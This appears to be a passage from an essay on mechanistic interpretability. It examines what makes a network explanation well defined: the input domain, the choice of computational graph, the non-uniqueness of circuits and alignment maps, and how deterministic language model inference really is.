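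Several subcircuits get all four inputs right, and many of these do not contain one another. Preferring the subcircuit with the fewest connections doesn't always identify a single one, because some have the same number of connections arranged differently. Rios therefore widens the domain by adding noise to the four inputs and by stretching them, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10). Rios chooses to count 1 as the right answer for (0, 10), but exclusive-or can be extended in other ways. For example, the hand-built network returns −8 for that input and its rival returns 10.

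In Scenario A, Rios trained the network on inputs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Subcircuits 34 and 44 ranked highest. Under noise, subcircuit 34 agreed with the full network's answers more often, although subcircuit 44 seemed to follow the network's logits more closely around (0, 0). The two showed no clear difference on stretched inputs.

In Scenario B, Rios trained the network with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001). The subcircuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Subcircuit 44 did better than subcircuit 47 under noise but worse on stretched inputs. Some subcircuits outperformed the full network under noise, which made them less faithful accounts of the network because they were right where it was wrong.

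According to Rios, without noise, training constrains the network only at the four points, and its behaviour elsewhere depends on the path training happened to take. Rios suggests that output comparisons are only as reliable as how well the full network has learned the rule behind the correct answers. Rios calls this suggestive, and one small network per scenario can't support a stronger claim. But a single reversal is enough to show that "the most faithful subcircuit" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the inputs. Rios later uses interventions to separate numbers 34 and 44.

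### Interpretability illusions

Researchers had already run into unstated domains when explaining language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The study found the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron and looked for what they had in common. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. For the same neuron, the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people pulling things from pockets and briefcases.

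Neuron 221 was not unusual, since annotators who looked at 25 neurons found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four data sets. They found patterns about as often for randomly chosen directions in the model's activation space (82 per cent of the time) as for neurons (80 per cent), compared with 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. Part of the reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together and each data set occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble one another.

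The explanation "Neuron 221 detects questions about songs" thus leaves its domain, Quora questions, unstated. It also omits a second restriction, that the annotators saw only the ten sentences with the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several data sets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing each set of prompts from at least two sources, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur for neurons that respond most strongly in only one kind of text.

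In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a related problem in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer's attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for every token it can draw information from, and draws mostly from tokens whose keys match the query. Researchers often simplify these keys and queries by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most.

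Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. When they simplified the model by keeping only four dimensions of the keys and queries, it made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was almost perfect. A different simplification, in which the attention head attends only to the best match, was faithful to the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

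In a second experiment, simplified versions of models trained on Java code matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages. Features that matter for new inputs may account for little of the variation on familiar ones, so a simplification that keeps only the largest variations discards those features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in which a network still identified an easy feature perfectly when only two dimensions were kept, but identified a hard feature no better than chance with fewer than four.

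### Whether circuits transfer

Recent work asks the same question about circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. In three language models, they found a circuit for each variant and tried it on related ones. Their measure of faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled too. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it is no better than nothing.

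The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one of the tasks, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then says what is in a box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Using a broader data set does not solve this problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with box prompts, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on one task alone did badly on the other (−0.17 for the arithmetic circuit on boxes and 0.12 for the box circuit on arithmetic). The single circuit had evidently combined parts of two mechanisms, which could not be inferred from its good scores.

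Even a single template may be too broad a domain for one explanation. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits GPT-2 uses for IOI fall into two groups, depending on whether the recipient's name comes first or second. When it comes second, one important attention head receives a signal automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that signal would be useless, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depend more on the prompt's wording than on the order of the names. *Query Circuits* (2025) narrows the domain as far as possible, to a single user prompt, and the resulting circuit yields no prediction about any other prompt.

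Circuits that look different on different inputs may still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model should follow "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked on the other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the *same* frequency also gave different circuits. The search seems to pick one of many equally good subgraphs, and small changes in the data affect which one it picks. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished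 the rules.

The two sets of results are compatible. Rai and colleagues mostly rely on failures to transfer, which is the test Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. Franco and colleagues group circuits by overlap, which is weaker evidence, although the different signals reaching the same head support their interpretation. It also seems plausible that copying a rare word needs no special mechanism, while finding the eighth item in a list needs a mechanism that finding the first does not.

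### The fewest features that guarantee an output

An abductive explanation is defined relative to an input domain D. A set S of input features is sufficient for the network's output on an input x if every input in D that agrees with x on S gets the same output. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Unlike a heatmap, it guarantees that the output stays the same when the other features change, but only for inputs in D.

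Take the exclusive-or network and the input (1, 0), for which the output is 1:

| Domain | Smallest sufficient set for (1, 0) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | x1 and x2 | Changing either input changes the output |
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | x1 | No other input has x1 = 1 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | none | The output is always 1 |

Shrinking the domain D can never make the smallest sufficient set larger, because a set that is sufficient on all of D is also sufficient on any part of it. Shortening an explanation this way is often legitimate. For example, a loan application may list both age and date of birth, and the explanation need not cover applicants whose two answers contradict each other. But in the last row of the table, the explanation is empty only because the domain excludes the inputs that give 0, so it reflects the choice of domain and almost nothing about the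 network.

These explanations also don't determine the mechanism. The definition depends only on outputs, so the hand-built network and its rival have identical sufficient sets on the four binary inputs. For language models, the guarantee is also hard to check. If ten tokens of a 12-token prompt are sufficient for GPT-2's next token, the guarantee must hold for about 2.5 billion combinations of the other two.

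### Activations that no input produces

Looking inside a network helps when its outputs don't distinguish between explanations, but interventions can put the network in states that no input produces. On the four binary inputs, the hand-built network's hidden units (h1, h2) take only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Forcing h2 to 0 on the input (1, 1) produces (2, 0), which gives the output of 2 in the earlier table of interventions. No input can produce this state, even outside D, because h1 = 2 requires the inputs to sum to 2, and then h2 is 1.

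*The Hittite problem* (Arora, 2023) raises this worry about setting activations to zero in language models, where a value other than zero might represent "no information". Models trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, are a partial exception. They learn to work with zeroed units, so zeroing one may show little.

A common remedy is to copy the replacement value from a run on another input, but this only partly solves the problem. In the small network, h2 = 0 occurs on (0, 1), but copying it into the run on (1, 1) again gives (2, 0). Copying h1 as well gives the ordinary state (1, 0), but then the experiment no longer isolates h2. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice between zeros, averages and values from other inputs can change which circuit a search finds. Franco and colleagues trace circuits from a single ordinary run, without patching in any activations.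 But they decide which signals matter by calculating what the attention would have been without them, and that state may not be produced by any input either.

An intervention on h1 or h2 has a definite result because the equation y = h1 − 2·h2 holds for all values of h1 and h2. That is enough to support a claim about the graph, but not a claim about how the network handles the inputs in D. Suppose we add a unit h5 = ReLU(h2 − h1) and change the output to y = h1 − 2·h2 + h5. Since h2 never exceeds h1, the new unit is 0 on every possible input. But if someone forces h1 to 0 on (1, 1), h5 becomes 1 and the output is −1 instead of −2, so the result of the intervention depends on a unit that plays no role in anything the network normally does.

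An explanation should state the range of activations it covers as well as the range of inputs. In *Poking and editing the circuits*, Rios separates interventions that keep a unit near its usual values from those that push it far outside them. Setting units outside the subcircuit to ordinary values hardly affected the behaviour, but setting them to extreme values broke the match between the full network and every subcircuit. Setting units inside the subcircuit to extreme values was uninformative, since most subcircuits passed that test, probably because tanh is almost flat at the extremes. A claim that a subcircuit is faithful under intervention can therefore be true for one range of activations and false for the other.

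### Stating the domain in advance

If nobody has to state an explanation's domain beforehand, its defenders can exclude any input on which it fails. Someone who offers y = x1 + x2 as an explanation of exclusive-or can say, when it fails on (1, 1), that it covered only the other three inputs. The person who labelled neuron 221 a detector of song questions can likewise say that the label covered only text from Quora. After enough exclusions, the domain is just the set of inputs on which the explanation works, and no test could count against it.

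Rai and colleagues argue that researchers should not fix a circuit's scope in advance with a task label, because one label may cover several mechanisms. They propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. In the seven pairs of variants whose circuits did not transfer at all, this method mostly put the two variants in separate groups. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

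Separating searching from testing resolves the disagreement. Researchers can let the data suggest a domain if they then fix it and test the explanation on inputs they haven't used. They also need a rule for which inputs belong to the domain, and that rule can't depend on whether the explanation succeeds. "Prompts in which the recipient's name comes second" is such a rule. If the domain is a cluster of prompts, researchers also need to specify how to decide whether a new prompt belongs to it, which Rai and colleagues list as an open problem.

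Stating claims before the test is practical even for fairly large models. He and colleagues registered claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted a range for the number of interventions each test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range about nine times in ten.

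## Computational graph: which description of the network

Rios's second premise requires a single computational graph as well as an input domain. But people use the word "model" for several things, only one of which is a graph, and the same network can have many graphs.

### Function, graph, code and process

A function pairs each input with an output but doesn't specify how to compute that output. A computational graph includes the steps. On the four binary inputs, the hand-built exclusive-or network and its rival compute the same function but have different graphs, because one adds the inputs and the other subtracts them.

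Code is the text that makes a computer carry out a graph. A programmer could write the hand-built network as three lines of arithmetic or as a matrix multiplication, and both programs would have the same graph. The process is one run of a program on one machine. It happens at a particular time, uses electricity and can fail halfway.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic mathematical functions from input embeddings to output embeddings. They also use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. They place the matrix multiplications with the model's weights at the implementation level, along with the hardware, so on their view a graph with all its weights filled in is not yet an algorithm.

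Rios's proposal requires the graph rather than the function, the code or the process. The function alone doesn't determine the results of interventions, and the code and the process include details of the software and chips that Rios sets aside.

### One function, many graphs

Swapping h1 and h2 in the exclusive-or network, together with their weights, changes the list of numbers but not the outputs. A layer of k units has k! orderings (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of 3,072 hidden units, and we could reorder the units in each layer in about 10^9381 ways without changing the function.

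ReLU units allow another change. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by c and divide its output weights by c. With c = 10 for the second hidden unit, the exclusive-or network becomes:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2′ = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10)

y = h1 − 0.2·h2′

On (1, 1), h2′ is 10 where h2 was 1, and the output is 2 − 0.2·10 = 0, as before. The two versions give the same output for every pair of real numbers. But on (1, 1), the first hidden unit has the larger activation in the original, and the second has the larger one in the new version. Ranking units by the size of their activations therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of c. The effect of forcing a unit to a given value also depends on c. On (0, 1), forcing h2 to 1 gives an output of −1, whereas forcing h2′ to 1 gives 0.8. To get the original result, we would have to force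 h2′ to 10.

We could treat this like the difference between metres and feet, and count graphs that differ only in order and scale as one explanation. That seems right, but it doesn't cover rewritings that change what a unit responds to. Since ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), we can replace h2 with a unit k and add direct connections from the inputs to the output:

k = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y = h1 − 2·k − 2·x1 − 2·x2 + 2

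| Input | h1 | h2 (original) | k (rewritten) | y (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs again agree for all real inputs. On binary inputs, h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, and k is active only when neither is. Whether the network contains a detector for "both" or for "neither" depends on the graph and cannot be determined from the function.

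Transformers leave even more room for choice. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running total and adds its own result. Take an attention head A in the first layer and a head B in the second, and hold fixed which tokens they attend to. Each head is then linear, which means that its effect on a sum is the sum of its effects on the parts. If x is the embedding, the total after both layers is:

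x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)) = x + A(x) + B(x) + B(A(x))

The left side describes two layers in sequence. The right side describes four parallel paths, one that skips both heads, one through each head alone and one through both. With n such layers there are 2^n paths. The second description lets an experimenter delete the path B(A(x)) while keeping B(x), but it has no node for the running total. The equation is exact only while the attention stays fixed, and on a real machine regrouping also changes the rounding. The layers of hidden units between the heads can't be split this way because they aren't linear. An experimenter also has to choose the size of the nodes. Circuit researchers often treat a whole layer of hidden units as one node but split each attention head into four.

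The most natural reason to prefer one graph is its history. Training adjusted one particular list of weights and engineers saved it, whereas an analyst made up the version with k afterwards. But this reason depends on the code and its origin, not on the mathematics, and it doesn't determine how finely to divide the graph. The saved graph may also differ slightly from the one that runs, because compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, often merge and reorder operations.

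### The graph as a causal model

Another ground for choosing a description is what happens when we change part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define an algorithm as a deterministic causal model. This is a directed acyclic graph in which an equation computes each node's value from the nodes with arrows into it. An intervention, such as forcing h2 to 0, replaces one node's equation with a constant. In an interchange intervention, the constant is the node's value on another input. If we run the hand-built network on (0, 0) but give h1 its value from (1, 1), the output is 2 − 2·0 = 2.

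People usually use causal models when they don't have the equations for a system. An epidemiologist with data on smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer has to infer the causal arrows from statistics. The main tool is d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph which variables are independent once we know certain others. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, then among people with equal amounts of tar, knowing who smokes doesn't help predict cancer. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually also assume the converse, that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. They call this assumption faithfulness, but it is unrelated to how well an explanation matches a network.

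The assumption fails for neural networks, as Rios notes in the fourth essay of the sequence, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*. Each unit is a deterministic function of the layer below, so no graph over the activations is faithful. We can check this on the exclusive-or network, with all four pairs of binary inputs equally common. In a faithful graph, two variables with an arrow between them stay dependent whatever else we hold fixed. But h2 is 1 if h1 is 2 and 0 otherwise, so once we know h1, h2 can't vary with x1, x2 or y. And once we know both inputs, h1 and h2 can't vary with each other. A faithful graph would therefore have no arrows to or from h2, so h2 would be independent of every other variable, but it depends on both inputs.

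We can't tell from a record of activations which arrows in the graph are right. The equation h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1) gives the same value as h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) on every input, so a chain in which the second hidden unit takes its input from the first would have the same activations as the original network. We can tell the two networks apart by intervening. If we force h1 to 0 on (1, 1), the original returns −2, but the chain returns 0 because its h2 also drops to 0.

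This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to recover a network's structure from its activations alone, though it matters little to someone who already has the graph and can intervene on it. Rios mentions Factored Space Models, a framework that defines independence differently, as a possible remedy. Rios also points out that a causal model requires choosing the variables first, but the meaningful units in a language model are unknown and may be spread over many neurons.

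### Counting explanations in tiny networks

In practice, researchers look for a smaller explanation inside the graph and test it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests leave only one such explanation. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if exactly one candidate passes. They trained networks on Boolean functions (operations on 0s and 1s, such as "and" and "or"), keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively.

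Méloux and colleagues' first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained on exclusive-or. One way to explain it is to find a circuit first and then interpret its units. They listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and found that 85 gave all the right answers. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. An interpretation was consistent if translating a unit's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the gate gave the same result as running the unit and translating its activation. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

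The other way starts with an algorithm. Exclusive-or can be computed as "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", which describes the hand-built network, or as "(x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)", which describes its rival. A researcher looks for units whose activations might carry the formula's intermediate values and tests the match with interchange interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for exclusive-or that fit the depth of their networks. In this network they tried only two and found 159 ways of matching them to the units with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

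Larger networks had more explanations. As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

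Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. If we add the idle unit h3 from earlier to the exclusive-or network, there is one working circuit with h3 and one without, but they aren't competing theories. Méloux and colleagues filtered out redundant matches to algorithms, but kept every circuit that worked. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks. On simpler tasks, its networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with many redundant circuits, so a network can have many circuits but only one mechanism.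 Training methods that favor fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness.

Redundancy can't be the whole story, though, since two formulas with different intermediate steps both matched the same network perfectly.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model. A search method returns one circuit, and its users don't find out how many others would have passed the same test. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat such a circuit as a statistical estimate and check how much it changes when the data or search settings change.

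### Subcircuit 34 and its connections

Stricter tests can reduce the number of candidates. Rios's interventions had given subcircuit 34 a slight lead over subcircuit 44. The fourth essay uses counterfactuals, which here means combining two runs. One run is on a "clean" input and the other on a "corrupted" one. Rios copies activations from one run into the other, either for the subcircuit or for the rest of the network, and checks whether the clean output appears. This gives four scores:

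| Score | Activations copied | Direction | Result that favours the subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The subcircuit | Clean into corrupted | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | The subcircuit | Corrupted into clean | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | The rest of the network | Clean into corrupted | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | The rest of the network | Corrupted into clean | The clean output remains |

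Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity on the four binary inputs. Completeness and independence, which test the part of the network that an explanation leaves out, separated these candidates, and subcircuit 34 alone had the highest scores on both.

But the number 34 reflects only a choice of units, and the same units can keep different sets of connections. The top variants all had the same scores, even though some pairs of variants each had connections the other lacked. This is probably because copying a unit's activation changes the input to everything that reads from it, so the test can't show which single connection mattered. Rios suspects that activation-based methods may have reached a limit here, and plans to study the weights instead.

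Goodfire, an interpretability company, follows that route in *Interpreting LM Parameters*, which breaks a language model's weights into simpler components and studies how they interact on a given input. Goodfire reports that the components describe the mechanism briefly and faithfully, but that more work remains. One difficulty with analysing weights is that many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

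### Maps that fit any algorithm

To match an algorithm to a network, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables. In early studies, researchers assigned each variable to particular units. In later ones, they rotated the activations first, hypothesizing that networks store information along directions in activation space rather than in single units. To swap a variable between two runs, the experimenter translates the activations into new coordinates, exchanges the coordinates that represent the variable, and translates back. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

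They proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, at least for values that some input could produce. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
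5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations at each layer identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up the input, compute the algorithm's variables and write them into the new coordinates. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm then comes mostly from the map, since the network supplies little more than a label for each input.

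The hand-built exclusive-or network fails the second assumption. It gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so no map can recover x1 from them, and an algorithm that stores x1 at that point can't match the network. The rival network keeps those two inputs apart but merges (0, 0) with (1, 1). The information a network discards therefore limits which algorithms fit it, even with unrestricted maps. But large networks may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

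They also tested how well researchers can find such maps in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly before they were trained. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map's score stayed closer to the model's own performance.

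A language model with random weights can't identify indirect objects, so the map must have been performing the task. But accuracy was low when the test prompts used different names from those the map was trained on, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names. In a smaller network that compared two pairs of items, accuracy for one algorithm never rose above about 50 per cent. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small for that algorithm.

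Hilary Putnam raised a similar worry in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves from state to state. A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment. If the machine goes through states A, B, A, we can label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second state "B", and the rock has "run" the machine. David Chalmers replied that, to implement the machine, the rock would also have to go through the right states if it had started differently.

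The maps in the theorem meet a version of that demand, since they give the right result for swaps that never happen in an ordinary run. So requiring counterfactuals doesn't remove the problem if any map is allowed. The problem is less severe than Putnam's, though, because the theorem doesn't apply to just any object, and researchers can measure how complicated a map is or try the same kind of map on a random network. If the algorithm fits the random network equally well, the fit is no evidence about what the trained network learned. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the information is stored linearly, but otherwise see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

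### The case for one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that interpretability has a definite target, which they call the ur-explanation. This is the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on a range of inputs, in terms of the internal structures the model learned. For them, explanatory faithfulness (introduced earlier as agreement in the intermediate activations) is how closely a proposed explanation matches the ur-explanation.

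The small networks illustrate two problems with this definition. The version with h2′ gives an activation of 10 where the original has 1, so it counts as unfaithful unless we allow conversions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows the danger of allowing all of them. The chain in which h2 reads from h1 has the opposite problem, since it counts as faithful because it matches every activation on every input, even though it has a wrong arrow. Later in the article, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the causal structure should match at each stage, which would exclude the chain.

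Their argument for the ur-explanation adapts Putnam's no-miracles argument for believing scientific theories. Theories such as relativity accurately predict new cases, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So they are probably close to the truth, and the things they describe probably exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice, first to the network and then to a researcher's explanation of it. Neural networks also predict new cases well, so their internal representations probably correspond to something real, and there is an explanation inside the network to find. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations behave as representations under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong, so it is probably close to the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well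 defined and unique.

The enumeration results cast doubt on the second application. An explanation's success is evidence that it is true only if false explanations seldom succeed, and in the tiny exclusive-or network 45,543 interpretations passed the same test. If only one of them is right and all were equally plausible beforehand, each has a 0.002 per cent chance of being right.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the test was too easy, since the circuits only had to give the right answers and the gates only had to fit activations sorted into 0s and 1s. This is a fair objection to the largest number, but less so to the 159 matches that survived interventions. They could require an explanation to match every activation and every intervention exactly. That would exclude nearly all the rivals, but any explanation that passed would be close to the full graph, which they regard as a poor explanation.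 An explanation has to leave out detail to be useful, and leaving out detail allows several different explanations to pass.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that there is a single ur-explanation, but their argument never establishes that it is unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so we can't use the success of mechanics to decide which to believe. Elsewhere, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the *best* explanation depends on what the reader already understands and wants to do. This is compatible with a single ur-explanation, because people can summarise one thing in many ways. But Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the method of simplification fixed, and still found incompatible explanations.

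A trained network with a given set of weights performs particular steps, and a description can get these wrong. But this doesn't mean that only one simplified account of the steps is right.

### Whether several explanations are a problem

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network, so having several explanations may do no harm. Their example is a dispute over distributed alignment search, the method that trains alignment maps. Critics objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation may misdescribe the mechanism. Defenders answered in part that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model.

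The reply is convincing for prediction over a fixed domain. Anyone who only wants the outputs on the four binary inputs can use the hand-built network, its rival or the version with k.

Control is more demanding, because explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different results for the next intervention. The original network and the chain behave the same until someone sets h1 to a new value. By contrast, no experiment could distinguish the two formulations of mechanics. Redundant circuits also make control harder in practice, because an engineer who disables one circuit to remove a behaviour may find that another still produces it.

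Suppose an engineer wants to change the hand-built network to compute ordinary "or", which gives 1 on (1, 1). With the original graph, the engineer only needs to change h2's output weight from −2 to −1. Someone who believed the rival's formula would look for a unit that detects "x1 and not x2" and find none. The version with k predicts every output correctly, but the saved file contains no k to edit. For control, then, the better graph is the one whose parts people can change, which for most purposes is the one in the file.

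## Deterministic inference: what is fixed and by what

Rios's third premise is that inference is deterministic, so the input domain and the graph fix every output. "Deterministic" can mean that the mathematics defines only one output for each input, that a program returns the same output whenever it runs on the same input, or that a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same reply. The premise holds without further assumptions only in the first sense.

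### Five things that could stay the same

The table lists what each claim needs besides an input and a graph. A batch is the set of requests that a server processes together.

| What stays the same | What it needs besides an input and a graph |
|---|---|
| The output of the ideal function | Nothing, if the graph has no random steps and handles one request at a time |
| The result of repeating a run on one machine | The program, the machine, the number format and the rest of the batch |
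| The result whatever else is in the batch | A program whose order of operations doesn't depend on the batch |
| The result on any machine | Rules for the arithmetic, down to the last rounding, that every machine follows |
| The text a user sees | The rule for choosing tokens, its settings and any random numbers it uses |

The ideal function is what the graph computes if the arithmetic is exact. A function has one output per input, so this one is deterministic by definition, provided the graph contains no random step. Dropout is a random step, but *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, notes that standard software turns it off after training.

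The output for one request can also depend on other requests processed in the same batch. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and in some designs each subnetwork can process only a limited number of tokens at a time. Tokens from another user's request can use up that capacity and change which operations apply to ours. The output is then a function of the whole batch, and exact arithmetic would not change that.

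The executed function is what a particular program on particular hardware computes, including rounding. When run again on the same batch, it usually gives the same result. Some routines can give different results because they add numbers in whatever order parallel processors finish, but Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), reports that a typical run of a language model rarely uses one.

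A run can be repeated only if nothing interferes. Hempel (1962) points out in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* that the laws of mechanics and today's planetary positions don't entail where Mars will be next year unless we add that no unexpected comet will hit it. For a network, the corresponding premise rules out hardware faults, among other things.

Most users of commercial models can't control the batch, whose size can change the order in which a program adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stochastic CHAOS* that whether a server running such a model is deterministic depends on what we count as its input. The server may well be deterministic if the input is the entire batch, but it isn't if the input is one user's prompt. A defender of premise 3 could count the entire batch as the input, but the input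 would then include strangers' requests, which the person asking for an explanation can't see.

Engineers can instead make the program batch-invariant. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test of this in SGLang, a program for serving language models. The team took prompts of several lengths from one long text and batched them at random. In normal mode, prompts of one length produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials. In deterministic mode, there was only one output for each length.

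A batch-invariant program may still give different results on different machines. Joshi and colleagues say the low-level arithmetic can change with the graphics chip model, the driver version and updates to software libraries.

Fixed text requires a fixed way of choosing tokens, but it doesn't always require fixed logits. Under greedy decoding, a small change in the logits can change which token is chosen only when the top tokens are nearly level. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model continues a list of ingredients with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, and a tiny numerical change swaps their order. Later tokens then depend on a different context, so the rest of the recipe may also differ. They also cite tests in which a model's accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between greedy runs on the same questions, although final answers often varied less than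 wording.

### How reproducible experiments on networks are

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast interpretability with the natural sciences, writing that in interpretability "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible".

The claim about precision holds for the executed function. Someone who copies an activation from a computer's memory gets every digit the computer stored, whereas a biologist who records a nerve cell's voltage has to allow for instrument error. But the stored number is already rounded, so it only approximates the value in the ideal function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can intervene to arbitrarily high precision. This is true in theory, but on a machine they can set a unit only to values that the number format can represent.

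The ideal function is trivially reproducible, but nobody runs it. Researchers can reproduce the executed function's outputs if they have the weights, keep the same software and hardware, and control the batch. Another laboratory may get different outputs when it repeats the experiment on different chips, and people who study a commercial model over the internet often can't reproduce their results. OpenAI lets users set a seed (a starting value for random choices) and returns a code that identifies the server's configuration, but according to Joshi and colleagues it promises only "mostly consistent" results.

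Two runs can produce the same text with different token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies this variation and suggests that an attacker might use it to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. If so, the probabilities must contain information about things that are in neither the prompt nor the graph.

A careful laboratory can therefore make a network's runs perfectly reproducible, but this doesn't happen automatically. The contrast with biology mostly holds, since no biologist can restart a cell from exactly the same state.

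### The network gives probabilities and a sampler picks the words
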